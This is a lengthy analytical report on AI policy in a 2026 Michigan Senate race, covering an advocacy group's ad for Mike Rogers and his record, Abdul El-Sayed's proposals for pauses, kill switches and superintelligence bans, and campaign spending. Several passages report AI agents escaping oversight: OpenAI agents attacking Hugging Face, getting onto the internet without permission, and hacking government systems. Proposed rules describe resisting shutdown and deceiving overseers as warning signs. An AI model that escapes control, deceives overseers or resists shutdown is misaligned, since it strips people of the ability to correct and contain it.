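The best evidence for calling ABF "pro-AI" comes from Kansas, where White reports that ABF bought an ad for Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican. The ad promoted AI and warned that politicians like Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". Leading the Future could have run much the same ad. A defender of ABF could reply that the complaint was about who would write the rules and in whose interest, and that a conservative can want safeguards without wanting Sanders to design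 them. That is consistent with Littlejohn's writing, but although ABF had launched by demanding guardrails, a viewer in Kansas would have heard the ad as a warning against regulating AI.

The Kansas ad shows how far ABF would change its message to help a Republican. But it is not evidence that ABF worked with Leading the Future, and one ad does not outweigh a year of organising against preemption. ABF is still better described as a "conservative group for AI safeguards", though its election advertising was much more partisan, and demanded less of AI companies, than its founding agenda. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were also El-Sayed's best-known supporters, so ABF had a reason to oppose him that had little to do with whether he wanted to regulate AI.

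## Mike Rogers's positions on AI

For most of the campaign Rogers supported faster AI development. Gander Newsroom (2025), a Michigan news site, asked the Senate candidates about AI and data centres in December 2025, but Rogers did not respond to several requests. His first documented statements on AI in this race are from March 2026, six months before ABF praised him for wanting a national security framework.

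### "Fearmongering" and the robot soldiers

On 17 March, Rogers spoke to the College Republicans at Oakland University, north of Detroit. He said he was in a company that used AI, and joked that people must be terrifying the students with talk of AI killing them, taking their jobs and stuffing them in a trunk. "Oh man, the fearmongering of all of that A.I. stuff," he said. A progressive news outlet obtained a recording of the remarks for Heartland Signal's *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears*.

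Seconds later, he described a video of what he took to be fully autonomous Chinese robot soldiers on a combat course. He called it "a little terrifying" and said he was scared by how advanced the robots were. The video was an AI-generated fake. Deutsche Welle, the German public broadcaster, had found deformed hands and figures that merged into each other. A ballistics expert told the broadcaster that some of the rifles ejected no shells and one robot loaded an empty magazine. Rogers reposted the video on LinkedIn in March, a month after Deutsche Welle published its findings.

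Heartland Signal had a political reason to pick the most embarrassing minute of the event, but the quotations come from audio, and the Rogers campaign did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment.

It was awkward for Rogers, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, to mistake a fake video for a real one. His two remarks are more consistent than they first appear. He laughed at the idea that AI would kill Americans or take their jobs, and he worried about the Chinese military having AI. That worry had some basis, since the robots in the video resembled those of Unitree Robotics, a real Chinese company that a House committee accused in 2025 of taking part in military programmes. Someone with these views could sincerely call for a national security framework in September without having changed his mind much. But a framework built around China might do little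 about the danger Amodei described in the clip ABF used, which comes from systems that American companies are building.

### What he endorsed in the White House framework

The White House published its AI framework three days after the Oakland University event. Trump had commissioned it in a December 2025 executive order, in which he told his advisers to draft a national law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with his policy. The order exempted a few subjects from the override, including child safety and most rules on data centre infrastructure.

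In the framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that placed undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating the development of AI models. It justified the second request partly by the importance of AI development to foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection against AI companies. It would be much harder for them to keep laws like New York's RAISE Act, which targets developers of frontier models.

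The White House wanted age checks and parental controls for AI services that minors were likely to use, along with features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also wanted Congress to ensure that new AI data centres did not raise households' electricity bills, and it wanted faster federal permits for those data centres. The two data centre aims are compatible if the companies pay for the extra power plants and transmission lines, but if they don't, faster building would raise bills further.

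Rogers welcomed the proposal without reservations. In his Rogers for Senate statement, he mentioned protecting children online and shielding communities from higher electric bills, but he gave more space to growth and competition with China. He listed gains in medicine, manufacturing and agriculture, and wanted the United States to secure its lead "before we get beat out by adversaries like China". He ended by saying that the choice was to "lead the charge or fall behind". The only threat to the country he mentioned was losing the AI race, and he did not discuss AI models that might be dangerous in themselves.

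He also did not use the word "preemption" or mention state laws. But he praised the "consistent, national framework" that the White House proposed to create by overriding state laws, and he urged Congress to "get this done". It is fair to say that he supported preemption in March, but not that he had agreed to every term of it.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was less impressed by the framework. He said in a statement on 20 March that it took some steps in the right direction but "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). He said the country needed, among other things, plans by national security agencies to deal with threats from advanced AI. That is close to what the phrase "national security framework on AI" suggests, and Warner asked for it in March, while Rogers was applauding the White House.

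### Jobs, trades and data centres

Rogers said little over the next few months about what AI might do to workers. At a policy conference on Mackinac Island in May, he proposed putting shop class back in every high school. The reason reported in *Mike Rogers Makes His Case to Become US Senator* (Friess, 2026) was that it would "give kids purpose". This is an education policy without a stated link to AI, although training in skilled trades could be part of an answer to AI taking over office work. At the same event, Rogers said that China must not be allowed to build or sell cars in the United States, again treating Chinese technology as the threat.

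In June, Lauren Gibbons of Bridge Michigan described Rogers as more supportive of AI development than the Democrats and in line with Trump's push for American leadership, according to *Where Do Michigan Senate Candidates Stand on AI?* (2026) from the Detroit radio station WJR. He also wanted Michigan to be a centre of AI infrastructure. In a July television interview, he said that data centres should have to follow rules on the electric grid and the environment, but that communities willing to accept one should be able to have it and "ought to have direct benefit".

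Asked about data centres at a Detroit news conference on 20 August, Rogers changed position and said, "I think we need to take a pause, probably". He then told the Detroit News that he wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centres in Michigan, until the state had a fair and transparent approval process. *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026) called this a "massive shift" that separated him from most Republicans and even many Democrats. Rogers was now asking for a tougher measure than El-Sayed, who wanted strict standards to protect the grid, water and local communities but had not called for a large-scale moratorium.

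The moratorium had little to do with AI safety. Rogers wanted to protect community control, utility prices and water, and to stop "pay-to-play schemes". These concerns apply whatever the computers are used for. He also ruled out a federal ban, so officials in Lansing would have made the decision, and he would have had no vote on it as a US senator.

Rogers's most prominent supporters, Trump and Vice President JD Vance, kept praising data centres, which was nearly the opposite of his own position. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of Rogers's news conference that Trump would "absolutely want" one if he were a mayor or governor, because of the jobs and taxes. When Vance came to Michigan in September to campaign for Rogers, he said, "I don't think data centers are that controversial". The quotation comes from an opponent's press release, Abdul for Senate's *JD Vance Comes To Michigan To Push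 Data Centers For Mike Rogers* (2026).

### The September framework

ABF's ad relies on a statement in which Rogers called for a national security framework on AI. The date and wording of that statement are unconfirmed. ABF's description of it, as Breitbart reported it, supplies only a label, which leaves open every question that would show how strong the policy was:

- **Threats.** Rogers might have meant Chinese spies stealing AI models, criminals using AI to hack hospitals, terrorists using it to design weapons, or companies losing control of their own systems. A law written for the first of these could leave the last untouched.
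- **Agencies.** Rogers could have wanted the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Security Agency in charge.
- **Duties on companies.** These could range from guarding their models against theft to passing government tests before a release. There might be none at all, if the framework only told the government how to use AI.
- **Force.** A company can ignore a voluntary standard when a competitor does, while a binding one needs penalties and somebody to enforce them.
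- **State laws.** The White House had already used national security as a reason to stop states from regulating AI development, so the phrase cannot reassure anyone who wants to keep those laws.

Other groups were more specific that week. On 16 September, two days before ABF announced its campaign, a coalition wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate about the AI law they were drafting. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government instead of AI companies, and for compulsory, independent evaluations of advanced models. It also asked Congress to set strong minimum standards and let states add their own rules. The signers included the Institute for Family Studies, which ABF had named as one of the organisations represented on its policy council.

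ABF therefore had a checklist from one of its own allies. If Rogers's framework had met it, ABF would have had good reason to tell voters so. Its use of a general phrase is only weak evidence that the framework was less demanding, because specific phrases like "independent evaluations" do not win many votes.

Rogers probably did call for something he described in these terms, because an advocacy group would be taking an unnecessary risk by inventing a public statement that reporters and opponents can look up. The ad's claim supports very little beyond that, and it does not establish that he wanted to place any binding requirement on an AI company.

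Rogers had two chances to explain his position on AI in the October debates. McClallen (2026), in *Rogers, El-Sayed Clash in First Michigan Senate Debate*, reported clashes over the economy, immigration and national security. A candidate could easily have brought up AI while discussing these subjects, but the topics the article lists, which range from the Iran war to tariffs, do not include it. According to CBS News' *In final Michigan Senate debate, El-Sayed ties Rogers to Trump* (2026), the headline exchange in the second debate, on 21 October, was about Trump and trust. It is unconfirmed whether either candidate mentioned AI that night. News reports leave out most of what candidates say in a debate, so the lack of coverage is only a slight reason to doubt ABF's promise that Rogers would make AI safety a top priority.

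### His record as Intelligence chairman

ABF asked viewers to trust Rogers on AI because of his years running the House Intelligence Committee. His main technology bill from that period was the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, or CISPA, which he introduced in November 2011 with Dutch Ruppersberger of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat.

CISPA addressed a real obstacle to stopping cyberattacks. A company that detects an attack may have information that would help other companies and the government stop the next one, but may fear that sharing it would break privacy law or invite lawsuits. The bill would have let companies share cyber threat information with each other and with federal agencies despite other laws, and would have given legal immunity to those acting in good faith. It would also have let the government share classified threat intelligence with approved companies.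 Participation would have been voluntary.

The House passed CISPA in April 2012 by 248 votes to 168, and passed a revised version a year later by 288 to 127. President Barack Obama's advisers threatened a veto both times, and the Senate never voted on either version. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that companies could hand over private communications without a warrant, and that the information could reach the National Security Agency. Rogers and Ruppersberger accepted some privacy amendments in 2013, but the White House still objected that companies would not have to take reasonable steps to remove irrelevant personal details before sharing information.

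The telecom industry had a stake in data sharing with the government, and News From The States reported that the industry gave Rogers nearly $100,000 while he was pushing for more of it. The donations do not establish why he wrote the bill, because companies often give money to politicians who already agree with them.

His other well-known work on technology was about China. In October 2012 he and Ruppersberger published the results of a committee investigation into Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment. They advised American companies to look for other suppliers and urged the government to block the two firms from buying American businesses. Rogers was early on that issue, since the federal government later took a much harder line against both companies.

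This is better evidence for ABF's case than his title of chairman alone. Rogers understood how foreign governments steal technology, and he worked with a Democrat. In December 2015, after he had left office, Congress passed a law on sharing cyber threat information that was similar to CISPA in approach. An AI company that found foreign spies trying to copy its most capable model would benefit from the kind of cooperation he wanted.

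Rogers's record is less encouraging, though, for anyone who wants him to regulate AI companies strictly. CISPA relied on companies to volunteer information and offered them protection from lawsuits in return. It did not require them to make their systems safer. It also included a clause overriding state laws that restricted the sharing it allowed. A similar AI law might help the government learn about a model's dangerous capabilities, but the company could still release the model. The privacy problem might also be worse than in 2012, since people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their crimes, and some of that could count as information about a threat.

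### State laws and ABF's aims

Rogers and ABF took similar positions on child safety and China. He endorsed safeguards for children online, and ABF's language about protecting the country's "digital borders" resembled that of his committee's report on Huawei. They differed more on work. ABF objected to companies that have workers train their own replacements, while Rogers had listed losing your job to AI among the things fearmongers say.

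ABF and Rogers differed most seriously over state laws. ABF's founders would accept preemption only alongside strong protections, while Rogers fully supported the White House proposal, whose protections many child safety advocates considered inadequate. ABF could reply that the White House, unlike House Republicans in 2025, was at least offering some protection in the same package. But the coalition letter that the Institute for Family Studies signed warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", and by that standard the proposal would still be a bad trade.

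Rogers's August moratorium fits ABF's commitment to subsidiarity, because he wanted a state to restrict the industry and said he was putting "local communities first". But he could support a moratorium in Michigan and the preemption of state laws on frontier AI without contradicting himself, since deciding where a company builds a data centre is separate from deciding what its models may do. Trump's own order had told his advisers to leave most state rules on data centre infrastructure alone. Unless Rogers's September statement addressed preemption, ABF was supporting a candidate whose last known position on it was the one its founders had spent 2025 fighting.

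### His investments

In August, The Lever, an investigative news site, reported that Rogers held between $1.7 million and $2.6 million in companies that stood to benefit from technology-friendly policies and faster permits for AI projects. The Michigan Democratic Party quoted the article at length in a press release. El-Sayed's campaign also used the article in Abdul for Senate's *ICYMI* (2026), and still described the investments as "up to $2.6 million" in September.

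The figures come from Rogers's financial disclosure, which federal law requires of Senate candidates. Candidates report most assets in broad bands, such as $100,001 to $250,000, so the public can calculate the total only as a range. El-Sayed's "up to" is accurate, but it gives voters only the top of that range.

The campaign's claim that Rogers could "get rich off data centers" is weaker than the total suggests. Of the investments The Lever named, a Blackstone property trust has the clearest link to data centres. Rogers held between $100,001 and $250,000 in the trust, and data centres made up 29 percent of its portfolio, so his share of them was worth roughly $29,000 to $73,000. Blackstone was also helping to develop a $16 billion data centre near Ann Arbor. The other companies The Lever named include three cybersecurity firms, Qualys, NowSecure and Constella Intelligence, and a quantum computing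 firm, D-Wave. These companies use AI, as much of the technology industry does, but faster building permits in Michigan would not obviously help them much.

His ties to Forgepoint Capital matter more for AI policy. Rogers owned stock in this venture capital firm, advised its board and had money in two of its funds, and his wife sat on its advisory council. Forgepoint had invested in at least 49 technology companies that use AI. It belonged to the National Venture Capital Association, which in June 2025 supported the proposed ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. Rogers's ties to Forgepoint do not make him responsible for everything the association lobbies for, but ABF's founders came together to oppose that ban.

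A national security framework could also affect these investments, since cybersecurity firms would be among the obvious sellers if new rules led companies or agencies to spend more on protecting AI systems. Six companies in Forgepoint's portfolio had received more than $6.1 million in federal contracts while Rogers was an adviser, according to Detroit Metro Times reporting cited by The Lever. He had investments in all six in 2024. This does not show that he wanted a framework in order to make money, and his interest in security is much older than these investments. But a conflict of interest is at least as plausible here as with data centres, where the pause he had called for would, if anything, have hurt him.

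The Lever also counted $148,000 in contributions to Rogers from people with investments in AI and data centres, which El-Sayed's campaign rounded up to "over $150,000". The donors included the Winklevoss twins and seven Blackstone executives. The donations are weak evidence of Rogers's views on AI, because outside groups spent more than a thousand times as much against El-Sayed and wealthy investors have many reasons to support a Republican for the Senate.

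The Rogers campaign did not respond to The Lever's request for comment, and did not explain his holdings or promise that he would sell them if he won.

### Why his position changed

Rogers may plausibly have been responding to events. Between March and September, the news about AI became much more alarming, and a lot of it fell within his field. The coalition that wrote to the Senate cited a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", several whistleblowers, and AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Someone who had spent years on network security might dismiss a student's fear of killer robots but still take seriously a report of AI systems breaking into computers. Supporting new rules was also politically risky for him, since Trump was calling the danger a hoax in the same week as ABF's announcement.

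The argument that Rogers was positioning himself for the campaign is strongest on data centres. In the week that he called for a moratorium, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned the technology industry in a memo that data centres were proving toxic in the midterms. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) placed his announcement among several by Republicans, including Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan, who attacked "big tech billionaires". Washington Examiner's *Mike Rogers backs data center moratorium* (2026) described it as part of a shift against AI among the party's candidates. Only a month earlier, Rogers had defended a community's right to accept data centres, and his reasons for a pause were complaints that people in Michigan had been making for some time. The September warnings from AI researchers came after his announcement,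 so they cannot explain it.

Rogers had a similar incentive on AI safety. On 9 September El-Sayed called for a pause in AI development, citing researchers at Anthropic (Washington Examiner, *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*). A Republican who did not want to repeat Trump's line or agree with El-Sayed needed a position between the two. The phrase "national security framework" suited that purpose because it sounded serious, drew on Rogers's strongest credential and did not obviously commit him to slowing AI development.

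Both motives could have been at work, and politicians are supposed to consider what voters want. The August moratorium looks mostly like political positioning. His September position is harder to judge because the warnings and the political pressure arrived within days of each other. It is also uncertain how much he changed. If the framework was mainly about China and cyberattacks, Rogers was largely repeating what he had said since 2012, and ABF had found a new use for it. Only a binding duty on American AI companies would have been a clear break from March, when he told students not to worry.

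## Abdul El-Sayed's positions on AI

By the time ABF announced its campaign, El-Sayed had published much more about AI than Rogers. He set out conditions for data centres in January, proposed public control of the largest AI companies in June, and called for a pause in AI development on 9 September. He published his most detailed plan for dangerous AI systems on 13 October, nearly four weeks after ABF's announcement, so it cannot be used to judge the contrast ABF drew.

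### Conditions for data centres

El-Sayed published eight conditions for data centres in Abdul for U.S. Senate's *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers* (2026), after companies had proposed at least 15 in Michigan over the previous year. Data centres would pay for their own power, and utilities could not pass the cost on to other customers or use the projects to get around clean energy laws. Utilities would have to use revenue from the data centres to make the grid more reliable. To protect local water, the sites would need closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Developers would have to use Michigan contractors with registered apprenticeship programmes, and would face penalties if they did not create the local jobs they had promised. Residents would have a say in approvals and get binding agreements on local benefits, such as buried power lines.

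El-Sayed called these terms "the bare minimum" in a statement that Gander Newsroom (2026) quoted. He told Planet Detroit (2026), a local environmental news site, that he wanted the terms to guide local officials. But he said federal legislation was also necessary because large technology companies were targeting small townships. That is a fair point, since a township with a few part-time officials is poorly placed to negotiate with one of the richest companies in the world. But the terms had no legal force, and a US senator could not have imposed all of them directly. For example, state regulators set household electricity rates in Michigan.

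In June El-Sayed told Bridge Michigan why he had not joined Sanders in calling for a national moratorium on data centres. He said wealthy companies would keep chasing projects anyway and that communities that passed their own moratoriums were waiting for the federal government "to set a floor that protects all of them".

El-Sayed's AI policy was almost entirely about data centres until the summer. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* rated his agenda less comprehensive than that of Mallory McMorrow, a state senator also seeking the Democratic nomination, who had already proposed reviewing frontier models before their release.

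### "AI Under Democracy"

In June, El-Sayed went much further than McMorrow with a platform of 22 proposals, published in full in *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026). The most radical proposals concerned who controls AI companies.

El-Sayed proposed requiring every frontier AI company to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI already had this legal form, so that requirement alone would have changed little at either company. The larger change was that the public would appoint or elect just over half of each company's directors, who could not go back to work for a major technology company afterwards.

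El-Sayed proposed making Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up controlling interests in frontier AI companies. Google and Meta build their models in-house, so they would have had to split off a central part of their business. El-Sayed also complained about Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, but those are minority holdings, which a rule about controlling interests might not have covered.

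On ownership, El-Sayed adopted Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares. The returns would fund an annual dividend for every American. He also proposed a tax on automation to fund retraining, longer unemployment benefits, small-business loans and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

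Abdul for U.S. Senate claimed in *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) that El-Sayed was the first to propose public control of AI. This depends on a fairly fine distinction, because Sanders had already proposed giving the government equal representation on each company's board. Equal representation would let the government block decisions, while the majority El-Sayed proposed would also let it make them.

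The safety proposals were closer to what other politicians and advocacy groups wanted. An agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate frontier models before release, and independent testers would check them for deception, manipulation and coercion. Companies would report harms from AI as drug companies report side effects. An AI system used to build or improve other AI would need the same safety review as the models it produced. El-Sayed also wanted mandatory interpretability standards, so that people could understand why a system gave a particular answer. Researchers could not yet reliably explain frontier models' answers, so a strict standard might have kept all of these models off the market.

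He ended the domestic part of the platform with a list of "AI No-Gos". It would bar AI from denying medical care, firing weapons autonomously, conducting surveillance without a warrant, making hiring or firing decisions, or replacing human oversight in life-and-death decisions.

### The call for a pause

On 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, El-Sayed posted a video about him and called for a pause in advanced AI development. He now thought his June platform did not go far enough, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause*. The Washington Examiner reported that he called it a "break glass moment".

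Four days later he appeared on the CBS programme *Face the Nation*. In CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*, he warned of the "pace of technological development outpacing the pace of safety". On the same day, CBS published its interview with Amodei, the probable source of the clip in ABF's ad. ABF therefore probably knew that Rogers's opponent was making a similar argument.

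### The contrast as it stood on 18 September

ABF could not fairly have told voters that El-Sayed had no plan for AI, given his June platform and his call for a pause.

Several of his June proposals also dealt with national security by any ordinary meaning of the phrase:

- **Biological weapons.** Developers would have to test whether their models could help somebody make one, in coordination with federal health and emergency agencies. The government would restrict models that gave meaningful help.
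- **Chips.** Sellers would have to know who their customers were, and regulators would be able to trace AI chips on domestic and international markets. El-Sayed compared this to the sale of nuclear centrifuges.
- **Military use.** He wanted a binding international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and no role for AI in nuclear command and control.
- **A treaty.** Countries would agree on limits based on the amount of computing power used to develop a model, and there would be an authority able to pause dangerous development. He also wanted talks on catastrophic risk modelled on Cold War cooperation over nuclear verification.

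El-Sayed did not call these proposals a national security framework, and he left out the subjects Rogers knew best. His June platform has no measures to stop foreign spies from stealing AI models or to defend computer networks against hackers who use AI. ABF could have argued that Rogers would handle those threats better, but not that only Rogers saw AI as a security problem.

ABF could still reasonably prefer Rogers. A conservative group has obvious grounds to object to the government owning half of an industry and the public choosing most of its directors. It might also think a ban on autonomous weapons would weaken the American military, or doubt that rivals would respect one.

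ABF's best argument was about children, whom it had made central to its launch. El-Sayed's June platform proposed nothing specifically for them, such as age checks, parental controls or limits on AI companions, while Rogers had at least endorsed the child protections in the White House framework.

On other parts of ABF's agenda, El-Sayed was the closer match. His automation tax was one way to act on ABF's vague pillar on work, and he shared its dislike of billionaires who take risks with the country's safety. Like ABF's ally the Institute for Family Studies, he had also called for mandatory, independent testing of frontier models.

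On the published record, El-Sayed had called for far more binding limits on AI companies than Rogers had. ABF was entitled to say it preferred Rogers's approach, but it would have been false to suggest that Rogers supported AI safeguards and El-Sayed did not.

### "AI Under Control"

El-Sayed is not known to have responded directly to the ad. His October plan, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), was written in his voice and published on the campaign's website. It should not be read as a response to the ad, because it gave other reasons for the plan. These included an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and later incidents in which agents interfered with US government websites and hacked Australia's public health system. El-Sayed criticised Trump for using the word "hoax" and repeated his charges about Rogers's "fearmongering" remark and investments.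 He did not mention in that passage that Rogers had since called for a national security framework.

The plan would start with a freeze on the training and release of the most powerful AI systems. It would also pause new AI data centres, which went further than the position he had defended in June. The freeze would last until there were safety rules, a way to enforce them, and a certification of safety by independent scientists.

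El-Sayed proposed permanent bans on *superintelligence* and *recursive self-improvement*. He defined superintelligence as any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks or could escape human control". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI, and each improved system speeds up the next improvement. He wanted to ban it because it could lead to superintelligence without the public knowing. This was a considerable change from June, when he would have allowed AI to help build AI after a safety review. The ban would be difficult to apply, because engineers can use AI to write code or run experiments long before anyone would say that it had taken control of the research. A regulator would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

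The plan treats some AI behaviour as a warning sign, such as resisting shutdown, deceiving the people overseeing the system or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. It would ban anyone from funding or releasing a system that behaves this way. Developers would have to prove that their AI was safe, whereas at present a government that wants to stop a release generally has to show that it is dangerous.

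Developers would also need a working "kill switch" for their most powerful systems. Cloud companies and data centre operators would have to cut off access when lawfully ordered to, which would cover cases where a developer could not or would not act. Regular drills would test these arrangements. El-Sayed noted that a bipartisan bill by Lieu and Moran already supported part of this proposal.

A cabinet-level agency would enforce the rules. It could inspect laboratories, block releases, and order a pause or a shutdown. If testing revealed a danger, action would follow automatically, and the agency would have to publish any exemption. Industry fees would fund the agency. El-Sayed wanted it to be independent, with a scientific board chosen from outside, but independence is hard to combine with cabinet rank because presidents can normally dismiss members of their cabinet. The president at the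 time thought the danger was a hoax. The automatic triggers and published exemptions would make it harder for a political appointee to quietly ignore a bad test result.

Finally, a developer would have 24 hours to alert the government when an AI system escaped its test environment, gained unauthorized access, or deceived its testers. The plan also included protections for whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* (2026). These matter because a company may not report an incident that embarrasses it. The deadline's effect also depends on when the 24 hours begin. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission, and the company took nearly two weeks to find out, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.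 If the 24 hours began at discovery, the company would not have had to report the incident during those two weeks.

### How it builds on the Sanders-Casar bill

El-Sayed described his plan as an extension of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar announced the bill as "forthcoming" on 3 September and formally unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Sanders had already urged the pause that El-Sayed supported on 9 September, but the bill was not yet before Congress when ABF announced its ad.

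The table compares his plan with the sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| | Sanders-Casar bill | El-Sayed's October plan |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the pause | A new regulator is running and has clear rules and a review process | Rules and enforcement exist, and independent scientists have certified safety |
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could be easily modified to do so; or AI able to disempower humanity | AI that outthinks humans across most tasks, or could escape human control |
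| Recursive self-improvement | No separate ban in the summary | Banned |
| Shutdown | The agency supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands | Developers and data centre operators must be able to cut a system off, with regular drills |
| Reporting of incidents | No deadline in the summary | Within 24 hours |

El-Sayed's most important addition to the bill is the scientists' certificate. Under the bill, a regulator could lift the pause once it had a procedure in place, even if nobody knew how to make the next generation of models safe. El-Sayed's version would make the pause depend on the state of the science. That is a more logical test for someone who believes the warnings, but the pause could last indefinitely. He made this problem worse by saying elsewhere in the plan that development should stop until "all risks to human safety are eliminated",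 a standard that no car, drug or power station has met.

Sanders and Casar's bill covers AI that *matches* people across a broad range of tasks, a threshold low enough that a strict reader might apply it to models already on sale in 2026. El-Sayed's wording, "most tasks," is somewhat narrower. The exact wording matters because the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

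### Objections and replies

Congress was very unlikely to pass any of this soon. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Gizmodo thought the Sanders equity bill would probably fail, but noted that people had also dismissed his pause on data centres before the public turned out to agree with him.

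Supporters can cite a Fox News poll from May, in which 77 percent of Republicans and 83 percent of Democrats wanted AI regulation to put the public interest first, even if that meant less innovation. The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* reported the poll but noted that it did not cover Sanders's proposal. Most Democrats in the poll preferred international coordination, but most Republicans preferred the United States to regulate independently, which is a problem for a plan that eventually needs a treaty.

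The Rundown AI also asked what "more powerful" AI means, since a pause would need a defined threshold. El-Sayed's June proposal for a treaty based on computing power is a partial answer, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a fixed limit would become less useful every year.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, asked Sanders, "Pause to do what?" He argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Sanders had just cited Patel as a knowledgeable writer on the OpenAI incident, which made the objection awkward. A pause could backfire if, for example, careful companies obeyed it and careless ones caught up. El-Sayed's October plan would use the pause to set up the agency and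 let scientists establish whether the systems are safe. It is less clear how the scientists would learn enough about the next generation of models if nobody was allowed to train one.

Competition with China is the most serious objection to a moratorium. In the spring, months before El-Sayed called for one, McMorrow told Transformer that such calls were "wholly irresponsible and unsophisticated given this is a global arms race". El-Sayed replied to the argument in his September video, saying that the country could not, in a race with China, "inadvertently create products that slip human control". Sanders (2026) made the same case in *Pause AI Development NOW*, arguing that an out-of-control AI system would be a problem for all of humanity, not just one country.

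If they are right about the danger, winning the race is worth much less than it seems. But the reply gives no reason why China would stop. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and use export controls, and El-Sayed wanted a treaty, but under both plans the United States would stop its own companies first and negotiate with other countries afterwards. A pause that took effect only when China accepted a similar one would avoid this problem, though it might never begin.

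El-Sayed's ideas about ownership and regulation drew criticism within his own party. In June he also spoke of regulating AI companies like public utilities. McMorrow's spokesman, Jackson Boaz, told Bridge Michigan that utility regulation in the state was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". El-Sayed answered that no other industry could cause "human demise" on this scale, and suggested federal oversight of banks as another model. Banking was a better comparison because bank examiners work inside the institutions they supervise and can act before a failure.

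Cost is harder to assess because the June platform contains no estimates. El-Sayed justified taking half the shares by saying that the public had paid for the research behind the internet and created the data that AI companies trained on. That argument addresses who deserves the money but does not establish how much there would be. Shares produce cash only when a company pays dividends or the owner sells, and fast-growing companies often prefer to reinvest. The October plan would reduce the value of the public's half, since a company that cannot train or release new models is worth less.

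Public ownership could also weaken regulation, because a government that depends on AI profits to send every voter an annual payment has a reason to be lenient with the companies that earn them. El-Sayed recognized part of this problem. He told Bridge Michigan that it would not help for the public to own half the stock if "we don't actually enforce the safety requirements", so he also wanted a strong regulator and public directors. But he did not say who would appoint or elect the directors. If the president appointed them, Trump, who had called the idea of Americans sharing in the success of AI companies "very interesting", would have chosen most of the board at every frontier AI company in the country.

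## The spending, the Maine and Iowa campaigns, and the election result

White puts ABF's recorded spending for Rogers at "just over $1 million." ABF's announcement of a "seven-figure" campaign was therefore accurate, but the phrase could also have described spending of almost $10 million.

Gil (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* that ABF and the crypto-funded First Principles Digital PAC together spent about $1.9 million for Rogers across the primary and general elections. White puts the crypto group's share at $810,000, which narrows the estimate of ABF's spending to roughly $1.1 million. But Gil links to White's work, so the two accounts are not independent.

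The exact sum, the filing dates, the companies ABF paid and the legal entity that spent the money are unconfirmed. Gil calls ABF a super PAC, while Congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future* describes a Virginia-based nonprofit that lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property. Both may be right, since a nonprofit can run a super PAC under a similar name. White's tracker makes this more likely because, according to Citation Needed, its spending figures cover independent expenditures by super PACs.

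### Reporting an independent expenditure

A group that spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures in a federal race must report them to the FEC within 48 hours of the ad's release. In the last 20 days before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. ABF announced its campaign 46 days before the election, so the 48-hour rule would have applied to any independent expenditures at that point.

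On the FEC's form, the group lists each payee, the amount, the purpose, the date the ad reached the public, and the candidate it supports or opposes. It also gives a running total for that race. Someone has to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the group did not coordinate the spending with a candidate.

On 21 August, WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, disclosed $22,819 for media production by Dixon/Davis Media Group in a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) filed with the FEC. The report listed Rogers as the candidate concerned and gave a running total of $951,774.45 for the Michigan race. A similar filing from ABF would resolve most of the uncertainty about its spending.

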